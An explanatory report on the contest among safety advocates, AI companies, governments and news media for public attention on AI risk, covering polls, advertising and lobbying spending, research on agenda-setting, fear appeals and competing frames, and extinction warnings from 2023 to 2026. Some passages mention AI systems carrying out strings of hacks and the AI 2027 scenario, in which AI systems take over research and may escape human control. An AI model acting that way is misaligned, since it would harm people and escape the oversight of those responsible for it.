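# How safety advocates, companies and governments compete for public attention on AI risk

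## Who competes for attention on AI risk, and what they compete for

Safety advocates, critics of present-day harms, technology companies, governments and news organisations try to influence what the public notices and fears about artificial intelligence (AI). They use open letters, advertising, opinion polls, election spending, lawsuits and official statements. The best-documented part of this contest is American, and much of it dates from 2026.

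AI brands spent $424 million on advertising in the United States in the first quarter of 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier, according to data from the market-research firm Sensor Tower in Marketing Brew's *Advertisers have spent $1.3 billion on digital ads touting AI*. Google spent $81.7 million on television advertisements for its AI products between 1 January and 20 April, according to figures from the measurement company iSpot (Marketing Brew, 2026). Yet by late 2026 most Americans were wary of AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), an Our World in Data article, compared five national surveys and excluded polls that anyone could sign up for. All five surveys had more negative answers than positive ones. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than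 concerned. That ratio of more than five to one is up from about two to one in 2021.

In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults felt positive than negative about AI (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

AI companies buy advertisements that sell their products, but people can enjoy a product and still distrust the industry. In Google's 2026 Super Bowl advertisement, a mother and son used its Gemini assistant to picture their new home, while OpenAI and Meta presented AI as a tool for builders and athletes. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of October 2026, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society but only 49% called it bad for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

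### The contestants

Safety advocates are researchers, non-profit groups and campaigners who warn chiefly of existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They want oversight, meaning binding public rules on AI developers, such as required testing, incident reports or licences. Polls are one of their tools. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,001 Americans. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up. An advocacy group has an obvious reason to publish such a number, but a later poll broadly supports it. When the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked a similar question three years later, 64% answered that AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say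 AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

Some critics of AI focus on current and near-term harms, such as job loss, bias, misinformation and harm to children. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research centre, told Vox in 2023 that OpenAI always limited its requests for regulation to "artificial general intelligence" or to models above some threshold, which left out everything it already sold. Her institute proposed "Zero Trust AI Governance", in which lawmakers write the rules themselves and do not rely on companies' promises. These critics often want oversight as much as safety advocates do, but they want it to start with products in use today, and they need the same journalists and hearings to make their case.

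AI companies and their investors address several audiences. Companies advertise to customers and, when they are preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic was in early 2026, to the stock market. They also lobby lawmakers, mostly out of public view. Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology firm, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The three companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million, a gap that the Argentine news site Infobae attributed to different accounting methods in *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The lobbying covered much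 more than safety. Anthropic's filing listed children's online safety, export controls and who should pay for data centres' electricity, while OpenAI's included antitrust protection for competitors that exchange information. Some investors also finance election campaigns.

Elected politicians and regulators receive everyone else's messages and send out their own. President Donald Trump opposes a slowdown because he says China would gain from it, and he has called warnings about AI a "hoax". On 29 September 2026 executives of six companies agreed at the White House to police themselves through internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", a term that does not imply legal force. Members of Congress had introduced at least 99 bills related to AI by October 2026, according to a count by the non-profit American Action Forum that POGO cites,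 but Congress has settled little. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents. Politicians also want votes, and AI could still win them some, because few respondents to the Associated Press poll thought either party had an advantage in handling it.

News organisations need audiences of their own, and they choose which of the other competitors the public hears. *Time* magazine's editors and reporters chose its 2023 list of the 100 most influential people in AI from a few hundred candidates, and 43 of the 100 were chief executives, founders or co-founders. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared what people on the list said in the magazine's interviews with the views of 330 Americans who matched the national population in age, sex,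 ethnicity and politics. The public feared that AI would get out of control, while the people on the list stressed regulation, so *Time*'s readers read about different concerns from the ones the public held. The researchers, several of whom worked at the corporate laboratory Nokia Bell Labs, suspect that talk of regulation draws attention away from profit, but published interviews cannot establish a motive.

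### Why the sides are not clean

Some AI companies warn about AI risk or support regulation while also promoting their own AI. Anthropic builds AI models, advertises them and lobbies like its competitors, but it also pays for advocacy in favour of regulation. Leaders of other AI companies have warned of catastrophe. Vox reported that OpenAI was asking for regulation in 2023 while it lobbied the European Union to weaken its planned AI law. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That overstates a real imbalance, and POGO's own article notes that some of the companies favour more oversight.

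Older evidence from Europe points the same way. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, studied 348 participants in the European Commission's 2020 and 2021 consultation on AI rules who had both filled in a survey and written a free-text submission. They used a language model to score how much concern each text expressed and compared the score with the same participant's survey answers. Business associations expressed more concern about AI's risks in their public texts than in the survey, while public authorities showed a smaller gap or the opposite one. A business may gain by sounding worried because it signals responsibility to customers and regulators. But the evidence is thin because the model's scores for safety concern had almost no correlation with the survey answers (0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match), so the two may measure different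 things. The researchers decline to treat the gap as proof of strategy.

How frightening a message about AI risk sounds is a poor guide to who paid for it or what action it promotes, so it helps to check both.

### What they compete for

Safety advocates, companies and governments all compete for the same limited supply of public attention. *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (Simon, 1971) gives the classic account of why attention is scarce. Simon argued that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", just as a place rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce (passage reprinted in Conversable Economist, 2015). He also argued that the recipient bears most of the cost of information, and told his friends to count the hours they spent reading a newspaper as part of what it cost them.

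Each new video a campaigner makes about AI competes for a limited supply of public attention. By Sensor Tower's count, more than 200,000 phone apps now promote AI features in their descriptions, and a warning about AI has to compete with those as well as with sport, family and the price of food. Simon's argument that information uses up attention was about how organisations should handle information, and he didn't test it with an experiment. It also applies to voters, because they too have limited time each day.

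He also thought that people have defences. We listen to a fast talker, he said, and find the hole in the argument the next day. His father's rule was never to sign anything in front of a salesman. Being heard and being believed are separate achievements, and research on communication keeps several terms apart for that reason:

- **Attention** is whether people notice a message at all. Clicks, searches, news volume and recall measure it.
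- **Persuasion** is a change in what people believe or support, caused by a message.
- **Salience** is how important people rank an issue against other issues, which differs from what they think about it.

An invented example shows how attention, persuasion and salience differ. A safety group makes a video in which an AI system copies itself out of a laboratory, and sends it to a random half of a town's adults. A week later, 60% of that half remember it, but support for compulsory safety tests is 55% in both halves, and both rank AI eleventh among the issues that matter to their vote. The video has won attention without changing people's opinions or making AI more important to their vote. If support had instead risen to 65% among those who received the video, with AI still eleventh, that would be persuasion without salience. Politicians could still ignore these people's views on AI, because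 they would be voting on other issues. Without the random split, the group could not tell the effect of its video from the effect of that week's news.

In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues, with 44% of registered voters calling it very important to their vote in the November congressional elections, against 84% for the economy. In the same year, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reported that 65% of Americans said government had done too little to regulate AI. Most people can share an opinion on an issue without making it a high priority. Pew's ranking may understate AI's importance to voters a little, since a voter who expects to lose a job to AI could reasonably have answered "the economy".

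That voter's answer depends on the frame, the aspect of an issue that a message stresses. A message about a new data centre can stress construction jobs, household electricity bills or the race with China. Most people encounter several frames at once and may accept more than one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 adults by CBS and YouGov. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. They wanted AI slowed but not stopped. Campaigners on either side could accurately quote only the findings that support their position.

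### Agenda-setting

News coverage seems to change which issues people consider important more readily than it changes their opinions. Researchers call the first effect agenda-setting. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972), the first empirical study of it, started from the political scientist Bernard Cohen's remark that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

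During the 1968 presidential campaign, researchers interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet firmly decided how to vote. Each voter named the main problems they thought government should deal with, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over the same weeks, the researchers collected political coverage from the nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts that supplied almost all of the town's political news, and sorted it by issue and prominence. The correlation between the emphasis on issues in the news and among the voters was 0.967 for prominent items and 0.979 for minor ones.

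They also tested a rival explanation, that voters mostly take in news about the candidate they already like. If so, a Humphrey supporter's list of issues should resemble the coverage of Humphrey more than the coverage as a whole. But in 18 of 24 comparisons, the voters' lists were closer to the coverage as a whole.

McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that their correlations did not prove that news coverage influences which issues voters consider important. They had compared voters as a group with the news as a whole, and had not checked whether individuals who read more about an issue ranked it higher. Editors might have been following their readers, although five of the nine outlets were national and none of the others was based in Chapel Hill, where the voters lived. The Vietnam War could have caused both the coverage and the voters' concern. The correlations also rest on only a handful of issues,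 which makes a high correlation easier to get. The National Association of Broadcasters, whose members had some interest in showing that broadcasting is influential, partly funded the study. Later work, reviewed by Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), moved from which issues the news covers to which attributes of those issues it stresses, which brought it close to research on framing.

If the effect holds for AI, a group that cannot change anyone's mind can still gain by getting AI into the news, and a company can gain by keeping the news on something else. Editors have plenty of material to choose from. In the 1960s, a newspaper used about 15% of what was available to it on a given day.

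Three questions therefore apply to every warning, advertisement or official announcement in this contest: whom did the public notice, whose view changed, and what happened to support for oversight? Counts of clicks, searches and stories can show whom the public noticed. Finding out whose view changed requires a comparison with similar people who did not get the message. Support for oversight has to be measured separately, because a person who becomes more afraid of AI does not necessarily ask for rules. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota quoted in the Los Angeles Times article, expected self-driving trucks to take his job, but instead of calling for a law, he said there was nothing he could do to control it.

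## What experiments show about negative news, fear appeals and competing frames

Most experiments on negative news, frightening messages and political advertising deal with viral headlines, smoking, vaccination, land use and elections rather than AI, and most predate the public argument about AI risk. Researchers gave different messages to randomly chosen people and compared the results.

### Negative headlines

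Negativity bias is the tendency to attend more to bad information than to equally strong good information. Editors have long assumed that it sells newspapers. But most studies of online news could show only that negative wording and heavy engagement are correlated. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) tested whether negative wording causes people to click.

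The researchers used old tests from Upworthy, a website famous for its "click-bait" headlines. Upworthy's editors wrote several headlines for the same story, showed them to randomly chosen visitors and counted the clicks, so a difference in clicks within a test could not come from the subject matter. The researchers started with 22,743 tests from 2013 to 2015 and dropped those in which the headline never varied. That left 12,448 tests with 53,699 headlines, which Upworthy had shown more than 205 million times. They registered their hypotheses before they received these data, then counted positive and negative words with a standard dictionary.

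In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to an average click rate of 1.39%, so a 2.3% increase brings the rate to only about 1.42%, or three extra clicks for every 10,000 times a headline appears. Upworthy showed the average headline about 3,800 times, so a negative word added about one click. A large publisher would still want the increase, since 2.3% of Upworthy's 2.8 million clicks is about 64,000.

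Other features of a headline can affect clicks far more than a negative word does. In one test, two headlines for the same story about children and cartoons each contained a negative word, but one had a click rate of 1.10% and the other 0.66%. That gap is about 14 times the average effect of a negative word, though some of it is probably chance.

Robertson and colleagues had predicted that words associated with fear would attract clicks, but they had the opposite effect. When the share of fear words in a headline rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much headlines typically differ), the odds of a click fell by 0.7%. The same rise in sad words increased the odds by 0.7%, joyful words reduced them by 0.9%, and the result for anger was inconclusive. Negative words express many emotions, so they can attract readers on average even if fear words deter some. A word list also measures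 fear only roughly, because a headline can frighten people without using any word on the list.

Earlier research had linked fear and anger to online engagement, but much of it measured sharing. The researchers suggest that the results differ because people click in private, while sharing tells their friends something about them. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) found that people also share negative news more, which gives journalists another reason to produce it. A safety group that picks the most frightening headline may therefore get more shares but fewer readers, though nobody tested both outcomes on the same headlines.

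The results by topic are more encouraging for anyone who wants AI regulation in the news. Upworthy's stories about government and the economy got fewer clicks than most, but negative words increased clicks on them more than on stories about other topics.

The random assignment in some of Upworthy's tests later turned out to be faulty. Matias (2024), who helped to publish the archive of the tests, reported that an outside researcher noticed that some had shown one headline to many more people than another. Matias's team suspects a cache, a system that stores copies of web pages to cope with heavy traffic. It probably served everyone the same headline for a while and then switched to the next, so people who visited at different hours saw different headlines. In their formal correction, Matias, Munger and colleagues identified 7,004 tests at risk, or 22% of the archive, all from between June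 2013 and January 2014. Robertson and colleagues reran their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results.

Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, compared 24,333 pairs of headlines and also found that negative emotion words raise clicks. Their result also survived the removal of the suspect tests. But they used the same archive, so they confirmed the analysis without showing that other readers behave in the same way. Upworthy presented itself as a source of positive news, and its click rates fell over the years, perhaps because readers tired of its style. The size of the effect on a news site in 2026 could be quite different. (Nobody funded the archive or the re-analysis, according to Matias.)

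### Fear appeals

Clicks measure attention, but Upworthy did not record what readers believed afterwards. Most evidence on whether fear changes minds comes from health campaigns. A fear appeal is a message that presents a threat in order to change attitudes or behaviour, such as a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet.

The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain why some fear appeals work and others fail. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of messages against heavy drinking, calls it one of the most widely applied theories in the field. According to the model, people who receive a warning first judge how bad the threat would be (severity) and whether it could happen to them (susceptibility). If they see little threat, they ignore the message. Otherwise, they judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended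 action would work and whether they could carry it out.

People who answer yes to both questions try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. Those who feel threatened but see no workable action try to control their fear instead. They avoid the subject, deny the risk or turn against the messenger, which researchers call defensive avoidance. The Minnesota truck driver expected self-driving trucks to take his job and thought he could do nothing about it. Under the model, fear appeals are most likely to fail with this combination of high threat and low efficacy.

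*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), which was supported by US National Institutes of Health grants, pooled 248 separate samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants in total. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder message, a neutral one or none. On a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour, the frightened groups scored 0.29 standard deviations further in the direction the message recommended. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 61% of people in a frightened group scored above the comparison group's average, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

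Fear appeals worked better under several conditions:

- The message included a statement about efficacy.
- It stressed both how severe the threat was and how likely the recipient was to suffer from it.
- It asked for a one-time action, such as a vaccination, instead of a lasting habit, such as exercise.
- Women made up more of the audience.

Mentioning death did not have the effects that psychologists had predicted. Very frightening messages did no worse than moderately frightening ones, contrary to an old theory that people shut out the most alarming warnings. However, only 21 of the samples allowed that comparison.

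The result on efficacy supports a weak version of Witte's model. Messages without an efficacy statement had smaller effects, but on average they did not backfire. Individual experiments vary widely around these averages. In an antismoking study by Wong and Cappella (2009), a frightening message had no effect with a weak efficacy message (−0.01 standard deviations) and a large effect with a strong one (0.81). In a much smaller exercise study by Wurtele and Maddux (1987), the largest effect (1.42) came from a threat with no efficacy statement.

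Researchers still disagree about whether to use fear appeals. *Appealing to Fear* cites earlier meta-analyses that found positive effects, no effects or negative effects. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a recent exchange in which Kok and colleagues concluded that such messages work only in very rare cases, and several other groups replied.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success, since a message can change what people think about a vaccine without getting them to have it. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that a frightening flipchart made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine. This does not settle whether fear appeals change behaviour,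 because Tannenbaum and colleagues included studies of behaviour and found consistent results when they analysed attitudes, intentions and behaviour separately.

The figure of 0.29 may not apply to support for AI rules. People can get vaccinated on their own, but they depend on others to pass a testing law. To feel that demanding oversight would work, a voter has to believe that Congress will act, that companies will comply and that the rule would reduce the danger. Health campaigners also tend to have the facts on their side and few organised opponents, whereas AI companies have lobbyists and experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The participants in the pooled studies were also young, with an average age of about 23.

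A few pooled experiments also hint that threats to the public may move people less than more personal threats. In a study by Powell (1965), a threat to the listener's family shifted attitudes strongly in the recommended direction (0.84), while a threat to the nation had almost no effect (0.01). But each comparison had fewer than 30 people, all men, and a threat to the listener personally shifted attitudes in the opposite direction from the one recommended.

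Policy messages should have some advantage over health warnings because people can act on them more easily. Telling a pollster that you support a law is much easier than giving up cigarettes, and calling a senator's office is a one-time action. But while support that takes so little effort may be easy to win, people may also drop it quickly when somebody presents the other side.

### When both sides have a message

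The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied competing frames, meaning opposed frames that reach the same audience, and published their main experiments in the *American Political Science Review*. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), they gave adults and students different mixtures of arguments about a plan to limit urban growth. They classified the frames as strong or weak using other people's earlier ratings of how persuasive the arguments were. The strong frames were protecting open space, for the plan, and economic cost, against it. The weak frames were building a sense of community, for the plan, and whether voters were competent to decide such a technical matter, against it. In a second experiment, they asked participants whether an extremist group should have the right to hold a rally, using free speech and public safety as the competing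 frames.

A strong frame moved opinion when people heard nothing from the other side. Two strong, opposing frames left average opinion close to that of people who had received no argument. When people encountered a strong frame and an opposing weak one, opinion moved towards the strong frame's side, and in some cases the weak frame pushed people further in that direction. The quality of a frame mattered more than how often people encountered it.

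Campaigners cannot use the theory to identify a strong frame without testing it first, because "strong" means that similar people found the argument persuasive in advance. A strong frame can also be false. In the experiments, participants read whatever the researchers gave them, so each side got a fair hearing. In a real contest, one side may reach ten times as many people, and the arguments then cancel out only for those who hear both.

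The effect of competing messages also depends on their timing. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman separated the messages by days or weeks. Some were about the Patriot Act, which widened American surveillance powers after the attacks of September 2001. Messages that arrived together neutralised each other, as before. When time passed between them, the effect of the first message faded and most people gave extra weight to the latest one. But people who deliberately evaluated each message as they read it formed an opinion early, kept it and gave more weight to the earliest messages.

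Speaking last therefore helps a campaign with inattentive voters, while speaking first helps with people who think the issue through. Voters rank AI below most other issues, so most of the audience is probably inattentive.

### How much advertising moves votes

Chong and Druckman wrote the messages for their own experiments, whereas *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 617 real campaign ads in 146 experiments with about 500,000 respondents. The ads came from 51 Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns, which had hired the testing company Swayable in 2018 and 2020 to test which of their videos worked. Swayable gave the academics every experiment that met their criteria and let them publish whatever they found, so campaigns could not hide their failures. Four of the eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable, and a fifth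 had worked there.

Respondents watched either a campaign ad or an unrelated public service announcement, such as one about texting while driving. They then rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Elections | Respondents | Average effect of an ad on vote choice (points) | Spread of true effects (standard deviation, points) |
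|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, Congress and other lower offices | 93,969 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, Congress and other lower offices | 101,782 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, president | 302,589 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The article's text incorrectly gives the 2018 spread as 1.5 points. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects this error and five others, none of which changes a conclusion. The spread is roughly half the average effect, so an ad that is 50% better or worse than average is not unusual. The average effect was smallest in the presidential race, probably because voters already knew a great deal about Donald Trump and Joe Biden, although the study was not designed to test that explanation.

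Negative ads had no consistent advantage. Research assistants classified each ad as mainly positive, mainly negative or a contrast between candidates, and recorded features such as anger, enthusiasm, testimonials and the use of facts. Features that predicted larger effects in one set of elections usually didn't in another. Only one, how "pushy" an ad seemed, predicted larger effects in both sets of 2020 elections, and only on how much people liked the candidate, not on their vote. The assistants barely agreed on which ads were pushy. Lau and colleagues' older meta-analysis of 111 studies also found that negative advertising had no average effect on vote choice.

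Hewitt and colleagues did not assign tone at random. A campaign may turn negative because it is losing or because its opponent has an obvious weakness, and either reason could distort the comparison between positive and negative ads. They also left out ads that argue about an issue without promoting or attacking a candidate, and much AI advertising is of that type. Their results therefore apply most directly to AI-related spending on election races.

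These numbers also come from people who had agreed to take a survey and answered questions right after watching. Outside a survey, many people look away, and those who watch have days or weeks to forget. Earlier research estimated that television advertising costs about $200 for each vote gained. Working back from that figure, Hewitt and colleagues estimated that effects in a survey are about 100 times as large as effects in the field. The average ad in the 2020 lower-office surveys gained 1.5 points on a simplified measure of vote choice, which by that estimate would be about 0.015 points in the field.

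An invented example shows how limited reach, decay and opposing ads reduce an ad's effect. Suppose an ad reaches 40% of voters and raises support for a candidate by 1 percentage point among them. Support across the whole electorate rises by 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 points. If half of that effect fades before election day, 0.2 points remain, or 2,000 votes in an electorate of one million. If the other side runs an equally strong ad that reaches 30% of voters and fades at the same rate, it offsets 0.3 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.15 points, leaving the first campaign with a gain of 0.05 points, or 500 votes.

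The 1-point effect on real viewers in this example is a generous assumption. If the 1 point came from a survey and the factor of 100 held, the original 0.2 points would become 0.002 points, or 20 votes.

Small effects can still decide close elections, and a rich campaign can make them larger because it can afford to buy more advertising and to test several ads and broadcast the best. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a Senate campaign with $5 million for advertising. It would gain about 25,000 votes without testing, at $200 each, and about 15,000 more with testing. A campaign with $1 million would gain 5,000 votes without testing and about 1,600 more with it. The simulation assumes that the ads that do best in surveys also do best on television, by the same proportion, which nobody has properly checked.

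### What this predicts for the AI contest

Bad news about AI will bring safety advocates only modest extra attention, and using it to change votes will probably be harder. A warning will probably do more for oversight if it comes with a specific request that people think could succeed, such as calling a named senator before a vote on a testing bill. A video that only describes extinction could worry viewers without making them more likely to act.

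Opinion should barely move where companies and safety groups reach the same voters with arguments those voters find strong. It should shift more where only one side reaches voters, where one side has far more money, or where voters have not yet formed a view. These larger shifts could happen in a congressional primary that few people follow or in a local vote on a data centre. Whoever advertises last should also have an advantage, as should groups with enough money to test many ads and discard most of them.

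Much of this research measured opinions or intentions soon after a single message, and none of it measured salience. This is a serious gap for AI because support for regulation is already wide, but the issue has little influence on how people vote. A safety campaign may therefore gain more by making AI matter more to people who already agree with it than by persuading people who do not. The research also gives no general reason to expect a frightening AI ad to work better than a hopeful one, so experiments with AI messages themselves are the better guide.

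## Public warnings of extinction since 2023, and whether they distract from other harms

A small group of researchers and campaigners had warned for years that AI could wipe out humanity, mostly in books and online forums that few people read. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months the group had a chance to reach a much larger audience.

### The warnings of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its stated concerns included propaganda and job losses as well as loss of control over civilisation. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, but no major laboratory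 paused.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of human extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak about the dangers, also signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement didn't call for any particular law, which made it easy to sign but gave frightened readers nothing to do. Witte warned against this combination of high threat and low efficacy.

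Governments noticed the statement. The president of the European Commission echoed it in a speech to the European Parliament (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026, *AI going rogue*), and Britain held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November.

The public seems to have been less interested, at least judging by online searches. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tracked search trends through the letter, the statement and the summit, and found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. In various polls, about 60% of people said that loss of control over AI concerned them, and that figure also held steady.

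The researchers work for two advocacy and policy groups, the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, and for the campaign agency Blue State. They want campaigners to talk about jobs and children rather than extinction, so a finding of low interest in extinction helps their case. Searches are also a crude measure of attention. Someone who had read about the statement on a front page had no need to search for "AI extinction", and might have searched for Hinton's name instead.

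Trippenbach and colleagues explain this by saying that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The claim about death fits poorly with the pooled experiments on fear appeals, in which mentioning death did not have the effects that psychologists had predicted. The lack of anything people can do about the danger is at least as good an explanation.

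### From the 2025 warnings to the alarm of September 2026

The three warnings of 2025 were more detailed than earlier ones, and two of them made a specific demand. The exception was *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April. It is a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and may then escape human control. Trippenbach and colleagues say it drew a short burst of media attention but doubt that it moved readers to act.

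In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want governments to agree to halt the development of superhuman AI worldwide. Soares means the title literally and thinks everyone's death is the most likely outcome, according to the Bulgarian news article *Наистина ли изкуственият интелект ще убие всички ни* (Vesti.bg).

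A month later the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did people outside AI research, such as Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

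Soares thought none of this had reached far beyond people who already followed the subject. "The message never broke containment until now," he said in September 2026, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun*. Daniel Roher released a documentary about AI risk in March 2026 and had expected it to have a bigger impact.

Warnings of extinction finally reached a wide public when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then for a few months at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post drew more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed him, putting the odds of human extinction within ten years above 10% and adding that Anthropic had no plan for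 keeping superintelligence under control. Two parents approached Representative Josh Gottheimer at his daughter's field hockey game to ask what was going on. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, called senators to a briefing.

It is hard to know why Coxon's post achieved what 30,000 signatures had not, because several possible causes coincided and nobody compared their effects. Coxon had given up a job, which makes a warning more believable. AI systems had also become far more capable since 2023, and several had recently carried out strings of hacks, which gave readers real events to connect with the warning.

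The 110 million figure counts views rather than people, and it measures only attention. Patrece Lucas, a mental health counsellor in Detroit, sent a clip of Coxon's television interview to her group chats. She told the reporters that a few friends agreed with her, while others "think I'm the weird friend".

### What AI news is mostly about

Researchers who have counted the topics of AI news stories have mostly found products and business, though people who complain about extinction talk often assume that the news is full of it.

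The standard early study, from Oxford in 2018, covered eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* summarises the results. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government. Musk appeared in 12%.

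Six years later, most of the people quoted in at least one leading newspaper still came from technology companies. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Of everyone the articles mentioned, 3.5% came from civil society organisations. Barakat, who works at The Maybe, a firm that studies the politics of technology, argues for a wider range of sources.

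Such counts also depend on whether people or software do the counting. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, had eleven people code newspaper articles from Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States, published in the two years before ChatGPT. Journalists supplied 63% of the interpretations of AI, business figures 13%, scientists 12% and politicians 3%. When the researchers used software instead, the politicians' share was 33%, because the program also counted people whom an article named but did not quote.

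Sources seem to affect the tone of AI coverage. *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles that three leading American newspapers published between mid-2021 and mid-2022. The tone was generally cautious, but more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its makers or sellers.

Business coverage is more positive. In Denmark, 47% of 498 articles about AI in companies in 2025 were positive and 32% were neutral, according to Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026). Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* also describes coverage that industry sources tend to lead. But University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that researchers found more criticism than they had expected in *The New York Times*, a Dutch daily and a Brazilian daily from 2020 to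 2023. The findings probably differ in large part because researchers chose different newspapers and pages to study.

Extinction has received a small share of the coverage of AI's harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the largest count of this coverage, covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. It used a language model to pick out the 16,312 that described some harm. An article could fall into several categories of harm.

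| Type of risk | Share of articles that described a harm |
|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, deception, elections) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, bias) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (over-reliance, mental health) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (abuse material, violent content) | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

About 1,180 articles, or roughly 3% of all the AI articles collected, mentioned existential risk. The period covered includes both the pause letter and the extinction statement. These figures are approximate because the model's labels for the category often differed from those of human coders, and the researchers could not collect most articles behind paywalls. The count also gives a front-page story about extinction the same weight as a passing mention of bias.

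Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones, at 9.1% against 6.8%. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study of six countries, also found a difference in content. In American coverage of AI safety and failures, right-leaning outlets wrote about machines that might wipe out humanity, while left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with weak guardrails. The researchers gave examples of this contrast but did not measure how common it was.

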